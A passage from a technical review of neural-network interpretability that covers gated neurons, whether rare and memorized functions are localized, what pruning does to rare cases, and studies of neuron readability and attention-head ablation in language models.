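With SoLU alone, the models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored the performance but may also have preserved features spread across neurons. LayerNorm rescales the layer's activations, so four small values can become large again if no single neuron dominates. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to see while hiding others in these weak activations. If so, the rise to 60% overstates how much of the models' computation became localized.

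Current language models typically use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron's activation is

h = Swish(g) · u

where g and u are different weighted sums of the layer's input. Swish(g) is g multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g, so it is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is about −5.7. With g = −3 and the same u, it is only about 0.3. So g mostly controls whether the neuron has an effect, while u controls the direction of the effect.

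A neuron adds its activation h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A ReLU neuron can only add w, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting w. The two contexts look unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution to the output in both.

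A gated neuron can also do two different jobs, one by adding w and the other by subtracting it, because its activation can be positive or negative. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations. Cammarata's audit of a language model therefore counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. Each side can have a single clear job even when the two jobs are unrelated, and switching off the neuron would remove both.

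## Are rare functions localized or distributed?

Most of the functions described so far, such as recognizing cars or closing brackets, come up often in training, but others come up in one input out of a million. In the toy models, rarity lowers both the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from letting it share a dimension, so we can't tell from the theory whether a rare function that the network does learn will depend on few neurons or many. Experiments on rare skills, rare words and single memorized examples have given different results.

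### Frequent skills come first

A network has to learn a function before anyone can locate it, and rare functions take longer to learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with the multitask sparse parity task. Each input contains 100 random bits and a code for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network has to report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. All the subtasks are about equally hard, but subtask i occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^1.4. The most common subtask therefore makes up about 35% of the data, and the rarest about one example in 17,000, or roughly one per batch of 20,000.

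The loss on each subtask stayed flat at first and then dropped quickly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly. Small networks and networks with little training data learned only the more frequent subtasks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the fall in the average loss took 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical subtask. It is therefore hard to tell from the average loss when a network learns a rare skill.

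The order of learning is easier to predict than the timing. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarest subtask would take about 6,000 times as long as the most common one. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that how fast the loss falls on this task also depends on the Adam optimizer's settings. With the best settings, the speed was between the predictions of this simple model and a rival one.

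A larger network may also learn more about rare subjects from the same data. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined neurons that have close counterparts in independently trained language models. In larger Pythia models, more of these neurons responded to specialized kinds of document. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so extra exposure to such documents probably doesn't explain the difference.

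### Neurons that matter for rare words

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that help language models predict rare tokens. They replaced each neuron's activation in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average, one neuron at a time. They defined a neuron's influence as the absolute change in loss on each token, averaged over all tokens. A neuron can therefore have high influence even if replacing its activation lowers the loss on half the tokens and raises it equally on the other half.

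They then ranked the neurons. Over much of the upper part of the ranking, influence followed a power law:

influence ∝ 1/rank^κ

A small group of the most influential neurons had more influence than this law predicts. Liu, Wang and Li call this group the *plateau*. In one example, it contained 1.7% of the neurons, about 11% followed the power law, and the remaining 87% had very little influence. The plateau was absent early in training and grew gradually.

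*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) compared rare tokens with common ones and found a plateau of about 1% of the neurons only for the rare ones. Liu (2025) found the same contrast in *No Clustering, No Routing*. For common tokens, the influence of 95% of the neurons was within 0.1 of the power law's prediction on a logarithmic scale. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons were more than 0.5 above it, which means at least 65% more influence than predicted if the logarithms are natural.

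In this layer, common tokens also depend heavily on a few neurons. Liu measured a κ of 1.84 for them, so the tenth neuron has about 1/69 of the influence of the first. If the power law held even for the most influential neurons, the effective number of neurons would be only about 3. For rare tokens, though, a group of neurons stands out from the rest.

If the plateau neurons formed a module, they would probably be active together and get their input from particular attention heads. To test this, Liu linked neurons with correlated activations and looked for clusters, using a version of the modularity score Q. Plateau neurons scored between 0.03 and 0.11, about the same as randomly chosen neurons. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also very similar (correlation 0.89). In GPT-2 XL, removing the most influential head reduced the plateau neurons' activity by 8.2%, compared with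 7.4% for a random head and 45% for all the heads in a layer.

A function can therefore have dedicated neurons that are scattered across the network. A researcher could list these neurons, but couldn't draw a boundary around them or cut them all off by blocking a single path.

However, the evidence for this scattering is mixed. In *Distributed Specialization*, the plateau neurons had modularity scores of 0.27 to 0.39, about twice those of random neurons, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. All the neurons came from one layer, and neurons within a layer have no spatial order, so "scattered" refers only to how their activations are correlated. *Distributed Specialization* also left out the rarest tokens because the results for them were inconsistent.

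The role of the plateau neurons is also unclear. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and found interpretable roles for 27. Five of these are nearly always active together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Neurons like these could strongly affect the loss on rare words without storing anything about those words.

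Balogh found something similar for neurons that an earlier method had identified as storing facts. The method selected many of the same neurons for nearly every fact, and switching off the top 20 for each fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons influenced the answer but evidently didn't store it. Balogh did not study the plateau neurons, but they too may mainly adjust how much probability goes to common words.

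### Memorized examples

Memorizing an example is an extreme case of a rare function, because it may help with only one input. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images in standard datasets a random wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorizing. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 normal images, they then switched off neurons one after another until the network's answer changed, each time choosing the neuron that mattered most for that image and least for others. In convolutional layers they switched off whole channels, each of which applies one detector across the image.

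Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a normal one. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less damage to the network's accuracy on other images.

These neurons were spread over several layers, and most layers were not essential. When Maini and colleagues reset one layer and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, the network usually still gave the memorized wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. Memorization of an image was therefore localized to particular neurons but distributed across layers.

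The number of neurons may be low partly because the memorized answers are fragile. If a picture of a cat has the label "truck", most of what the network has learned favours "cat", so a small change may be enough to change the answer to "cat". The gradients fit this explanation, since mislabelled and normal images pulled the network's weights in nearly opposite directions for most of the time it was memorizing. The experiment shows that a few neurons are necessary for the wrong answer, but not that they could produce it alone.

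In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed many memorized passages of text from the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 without specifying which ones. Their method uses *curvature*, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. The loss on a memorized passage rises sharply in certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so directions that serve only one memorized passage tend to have low average curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for 999 others has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts has an average of 1.

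The full curvature of a large model is too expensive to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. They found the main directions of the activations, v₁, v₂, …, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and those of the gradients, u₁, u₂, …, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. They then rewrote the matrix in terms of pairs of these directions:

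Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature of the pair ≈ λᵢμⱼ

They kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. They made this edit to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

The edited model recited 3.4% of a test set of memorized passages exactly, down from 99.9%, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. An earlier method that needs examples of the text to remove reduced recitation to 6.0% on the passages but only to 60% on the quotations. The edit also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Removing the weakest singular directions of the matrices in a single layer reduced recitation to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a similar perplexity, so curvature was not essential to the result in this model.

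The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorized arithmetic problems or needs precise directions to solve them that few other tasks use. Accuracy on facts about frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's CEO, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data.

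These results don't show that each memorized passage is stored in a few neurons. A single direction can involve every neuron in a layer, and many of the same directions responded to both memorized and ordinary text. In one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues think memorization is probably highly distributed. In the image classifiers they trained, stronger weight decay usually separated memorized inputs from ordinary ones more clearly.

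Pruning experiments also suggest that memorized text depends on many parts of a model. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that pruning all layers uniformly reduced memorization more than pruning particular layers did. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that were redundant for a language benchmark substantially reduced recitation and maintained or improved performance on that benchmark.

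### Why the results differ

The numbers of components in these studies can't be compared directly, because some studies counted neurons in one layer, some counted channels across a whole network, and some used directions. The functions are also rare in different ways. A particular word may occur once in a million tokens, but a language model constantly has to predict some rare word, so a neuron that helps with rare words in general gets plenty of training. The studies of plateau neurons averaged over many such words, so they don't show whether any one word has neurons of its own.

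Learning from other images doesn't help a network predict the wrong label on a mislabelled image. To produce that label, the network only has to override its usual answer, which may be why so few neurons are needed to reverse the result. By contrast, the network can predict many of the words in a memorized passage from ordinary knowledge of grammar and vocabulary, and it has to memorize the rest.

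A rare skill is different because it has to work on new inputs. The parity experiments show when networks learn such skills, but not how many neurons each skill uses. A skill would also be hard to isolate by measuring the loss on one token. Michaud and colleagues found that for most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting one token often draws on several skills.

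Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict whether a function is localized. It probably matters more how much of the function the network can build from parts it already uses for other things.

### Why pruning can harm rare cases unnoticed

Many pruning methods remove the weights that seem to matter least on average. Suppose that one weight lowers the loss by 0.01 on half of all inputs, while another lowers it by 5 on one input in 10,000. Their average effects are 0.005 and 0.0005, so these methods remove the second weight first, although its effect is 500 times as large on the inputs it affects. Removing the smallest weights can do similar damage, because weight decay shrinks weights that training seldom strengthens. This damage barely lowers average accuracy. If a network fails completely on a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the test set, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

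Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested what pruning does to image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and compared their most common answer for each of 50,000 test images with that of 30 unpruned networks:

| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a different answer |
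|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 would pass this test by chance, so 68 affected classes are weak evidence but 637 are not. The number of images whose answer changed also includes some noise. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the answer for 2,019 images.

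The affected images were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which got about 40% of them right. People who examined a sample judged that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. So these images were unusual or ambiguous, but they didn't necessarily belong to rare classes.

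In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, and on an older recurrent design. The affected texts tended to be longer and contain more difficult words. In datasets with many categories, they came from both common and rare ones.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) is the most direct recent test of whether compression makes larger language models lose rare facts first, and it doesn't show that they do. Wu, Semenova and colleagues compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, by pruning them or storing their weights less precisely, and asked them questions about well-known and obscure subjects from a dataset called PopQA. Even mild compression made 22–35% of previously correct answers wrong. Removing 5% of one model's layers made 19% of its correct answers about obscure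 subjects wrong, compared with 38–40% of those about better-known ones. The models still answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately overall. On another dataset, the differences between popular and obscure subjects were less consistent.

One possible explanation is that models answer some questions about obscure subjects by guessing from clues, such as inferring a person's nationality from their name. Pruning might leave this ability intact while damaging recall of specific facts. The models also learned fewer obscure facts to begin with, and may have learned those unusually well.

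Which abilities survive also depends on how the weights to remove are chosen. The curvature edit preserved logical reasoning and damaged factual recall, but *UniComp* (2026) found nearly the reverse with Wanda, an ordinary pruning method. Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its performance on knowledge tests and only 40% on reasoning tests. The tests may explain part of the contrast, because *UniComp* found that multiple-choice knowledge tests were the most robust to compression, and choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, removing just 25–30% of the weights significantly reduced performance on knowledge-intensive tasks while perplexity hardly changed.

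## How much does one neuron do in a modern language model?

Until 2025, most researchers who tried to reverse-engineer language models had given up on single neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Several studies published in 2026 contradict this view, but they mostly test whether a neuron has a clear role rather than whether a function needs only a few neurons.

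### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2023, Anthropic's raters scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 explained only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons well, or 1.7%.

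Shone and Dunlap list three observations that led researchers away from studying neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), among others, reported that many neurons activated on unrelated inputs. Models also seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons. Most researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders and studied their features instead.

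### A few hundred neurons for one rule of grammar

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour needs more neurons than autoencoder features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

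From 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest contributions (the circuit), set all the others to their average activation, and measured the preference m on new sentences:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others alone. The same formula then gives a score called completeness, which should be close to 0. A circuit that scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

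About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Those 200 are fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, and their number is similar to the number of autoencoder features needed. The attention heads kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, mainly because they counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of neuron activations. That output goes into the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Counting activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the usual method of estimating contributions, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the nonlinear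 parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one backward pass.

The connections between these neurons were less sparse. Starting with 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness.

They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 formed six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

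On most of 50 questions of this kind, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But the other 234 neurons also contributed, and because the 23 were selected, it is unclear how readable the rest are.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons across a whole mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On every token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose in each layer. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

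A neuron can be among the weakest on one token and among the strongest on the next, so the model couldn't necessarily do without 92.2% of its neurons. A function that comes up in many contexts might still use thousands of neurons in total.

They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of the neuron's effect, but some were polysemantic.

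To test whether such descriptions are any good, they had AI agents write one for each neuron studied and checked what it could predict:

- A model that read only the description could tell, with 95% accuracy, a passage that activates the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom has anything to do with, say, Colorado.
- A model also used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
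- From the description, agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The descriptions worked best for strong activations. These also had most of the effect on the model, which was not true in the image models that Oikarinen and Weng studied.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model without mixture-of-experts layers, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of the poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one job must be lower. If the poles were independent, each pole would have one main job in about 81% of neurons.

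Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it, because a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron does. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them, which answers the second of the old objections.

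### Facts spread over readable neurons

On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap partly agree with the older view. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They propose that a model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which a researcher can interpret.

A neuron can be readable even when its function is distributed across many neurons. Suppose the right answer leads the next best answer by 5 points, and 60 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. An experimenter would have to switch off more than 50 of them to change the answer. The effective number of neurons is 60, even though each one may have an obvious connection to the fact.

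The neurons are probably also used for other facts. The Texas group in Llama 3.1 helps produce "Austin", but the model presumably uses it for facts about Houston and the Alamo too. If so, removing the group to delete one fact would damage the others. A neuron can still be useful for other purposes without carrying a whole fact. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses single neurons to detect harmful text.

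There is a good reason for models to store facts this way, which is that a neuron per fact would waste space. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, treat an MLP layer as a kind of memory in which many facts share the same weights. In the simplest version of such a memory, each fact is a key vector kᵢ (the question) and a value vector vᵢ (the answer), and the weights are a sum over all the facts:

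W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the key k₁ gives its value v₁ times the squared length of k₁, plus a little of every other value whose key overlaps with k₁. The memory returns the right answer as long as these overlaps stay small. Storing a fact changes nearly every weight, so no weight stores only one fact.

Garcia and colleagues derive the weights of a fact-storing MLP without training. Their construction stores F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F·log F, which is the best possible rate because picking out one of F answers takes log₂F bits. Earlier experiments found that trained language models store facts at close to this rate.

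Storing a million facts takes about 20 bits per fact. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so if each weight held one bit, about 1,600 neurons would have enough weights for all the facts. Giving each fact its own neuron would take a million neurons, more than 600 times as many. Distributed storage is therefore efficient, but a constructed MLP doesn't show whether trained models store facts the same way.

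### What counts as one job?

All the figures for single neurons depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who judges the neuron by its inputs could reasonably count two jobs, but Cammarata counts one job that was extended, and thinks most apparently polysemantic neurons in language models are like this.

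Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on such choices, including whether to group similar idioms in two languages, but says the figure matters little. On this view, the reason two things share a neuron is more important. A researcher can work out the neuron's role from its history and connections if they share it because they are related, but not if they share it only because they rarely interfere, since the neuron then has no single role to find.

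Labelling can overstate or understate how many functions a neuron has. An automated tool labelled a neuron about the *Titanic* as having several unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, when in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations and found that about 97% of the neurons did not have arbitrary mixtures of functions, though the samples were small. Tigges and colleagues agree that the label depends on what one counts as a single concept, so they classify neurons by what they compute rather than by how similar the texts look. That helps, but someone still has to decide when two computations are the same.

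Critics also object to how much people have concluded from these numbers. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, because people so far understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Even a nearly complete list of readable neurons could leave most of the computation unexplained, since it also depends on the connections between neurons.

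### How many weak activations can one ignore?

The 92.2% figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and excludes the neurons in its shared expert, which runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues left all of those neurons on. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

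They then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within that limit. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
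|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether larger models look more localized therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons needed per token or the number. For someone who has to read the neurons, the number matters. Even the smallest of these models needed 14,000 neurons per token, far more than the 200 that control agreement in Llama. The two numbers are compatible because predicting ordinary text well takes many functions at once, of which agreement is only one.

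An edit can also do serious damage while raising average loss only slightly. The curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues badly harmed arithmetic but raised the loss by only about 6%. Tigges and colleagues call the effects of their cut on the model's abilities modest, but they also describe restoring its reasoning by bringing back some of the activations, which suggests that the cut hurt reasoning more than it hurt average loss.

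Cammarata responds to the worry about thresholds by arguing that weak activations mostly add related material. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. Cammarata would rather trust the range of activations that each neuron has learned than apply one cut-off to every neuron. This is a reasonable defence of calling the neuron readable, but it matters less for localization, because thousands of weak contributions can add up whether or not they are on topic.

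### Unusual text and random networks

The choice of text also affects the result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers want to understand models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the text they use to describe neurons should include unusual cases. The post suggests gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

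Tigges and colleagues also wrote new text, outside their corpus, to activate neurons. But they based that text on the descriptions, so it tests the jobs they already knew about. A rare second job is easy to miss. They report a neuron for Colorado with a rare second job, responding to tornadoes. If such a job accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's activations, a random sample of 1,000 activations has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

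These methods might also find readable units in a network that was never trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many cases, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

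A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. If a word always enters as the same vector, some direction in the activations will respond to that word, and that direction is easy to describe as "the word *boat*". The features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those of the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the description scores did not reflect this difference.

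Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features in the residual stream, not neurons, but the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is the same general kind of score. It is therefore weak evidence that neurons have learned anything interesting. The ablation results are stronger evidence. A random network predicts text so badly that switching off a neuron does no damage, whereas in Qwen, replacing a neuron with a simulated one recovered much of the loss caused by removing it. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, which is an appropriate control.

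### Does this contradict superposition?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons, while Liu, Liu and Gore found that language models represent all their tokens in strong superposition. These claims are about different parts of the model. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between rows of the output table, which are directions in the residual stream, and the 2026 neuron studies are about the MLP layers.

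If each neuron did only one job, superposition in the residual stream would be hard to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If all their jobs were different, the stream would have to hold 112 directions for every dimension. Spreading the neurons over 32 layers doesn't solve the problem if, as Shone and Dunlap found, outputs keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer.

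Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Her main reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were computing more things than they have neurons, we would expect the method to find more parts than neurons.

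Superposition still causes problems elsewhere in a model when its neurons are readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly clean features have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. Two unrelated features can then have a strong connection in the weights, because the direction that one writes to overlaps with the direction that the other reads from. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A researcher who reads only the weights would see these connections but couldn't tell that the model doesn't use them.

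Researchers still disagree about the MLP layers. Anthropic's researchers believed in 2023 that these layers use superposition too, and Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic. Changes in the models may explain part of the disagreement. The low scores of 2023 came from GPT-2 and a one-layer model, neither of which has gated neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets a layer hold more features while keeping its activity sparse. Balogh's recent study of GPT-2 Small fits this, since it found clear roles for very few neurons. But the tools have also improved, and applying the methods of Tigges and colleagues to GPT-2 would help show how much each change contributes to the difference.

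## What do ablation and pruning show about whole capabilities?

Solving a word problem or writing a program takes many steps, so researchers can learn little about how localized the whole ability is from what single neurons do. They can test it directly by removing parts of a language model and running the model on a benchmark. The results seem contradictory at first. In some experiments, removing five attention heads halves a model's score, while in others the choice of which half of the neurons to remove hardly affects it.

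### Five heads and a maths test

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads a model needs for a particular ability. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one at a time means running a benchmark 1,024 times. Bair and colleagues instead switched off random sets of heads and worked out each head's effect from the combined results. This is a form of compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a signal from a few measurements when most of its values are zero.

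For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, they ran the model 100 times on 100 problems, each time without a random 2% of its heads (about 20). They then fitted the equation

accuracy = β₀ + Σⱼ Φⱼxⱼ + error

where Φⱼ is 1 if head j was off in that run and 0 if it was on, xⱼ is the change in accuracy from removing head j, and β₀ is the accuracy with every head on. With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements, many solutions fit equally well. The regression chooses among them with an L1 penalty on the xⱼ, which sets most of them to zero. The heads with the most negative values are the candidates.

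The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. It will produce a top five even for an ability that depends equally on all 1,024 heads, so checking whether those five are especially important requires removing them together and running the full benchmark.

Zeroing the top five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points, from 78.5% to about 38%, and its score on a test of plain arithmetic by 60 points. Its average on four general tests fell by only 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points and had no clear effect on arithmetic. Mean ablation of the top five heads gave similar results to zeroing them, with drops of 36 points on GSM8K and 55 on arithmetic.

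Two of the heads, in neighbouring layers, accounted for most of this effect, and removing only those two lowered performance by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second, so a model without them may be less able to locate the numbers it has to combine.

A fall in benchmark accuracy can exaggerate the damage to each step. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it solves 77% of the problems. If its accuracy per step drops to 80%, it solves only 33%. But the model lost even more accuracy on the plain arithmetic test, which has far fewer steps, so these heads do seem to matter for calculation.

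The other heads on the list are less certain. With 100 runs, the method found on average a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues tested every head separately. With 300 runs it found about half, and removing its top five lowered performance by 52 points instead of 41. So the cutoff of five was the researchers' choice, and the model's maths probably depends on two important heads and many less important ones.

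Other search methods give much longer lists of heads. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell from the heads' outputs what kind of step the model was carrying out, such as calculating or finding something in the text. They then ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the classifier's decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference (working out something the text doesn't state). Suppressing the 59 calculation heads reduced accuracy on 100 word problems from 82% to 38%, about as much damage as Bair and colleagues did with five heads. A classifier can pick up any head whose output differs during a calculation, whether or not the model needs that head to calculate.

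### Heads that nearly every task needs

In most of their models, Bair and colleagues also found one or more *universal heads*, whose removal damages many abilities at once. These heads are usually in the first or second layer. Removing one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut its maths and coding scores to about zero and its general average by 38 points. The model often repeated the same output instead of making ordinary mistakes. On word problems it repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on one coding test it answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

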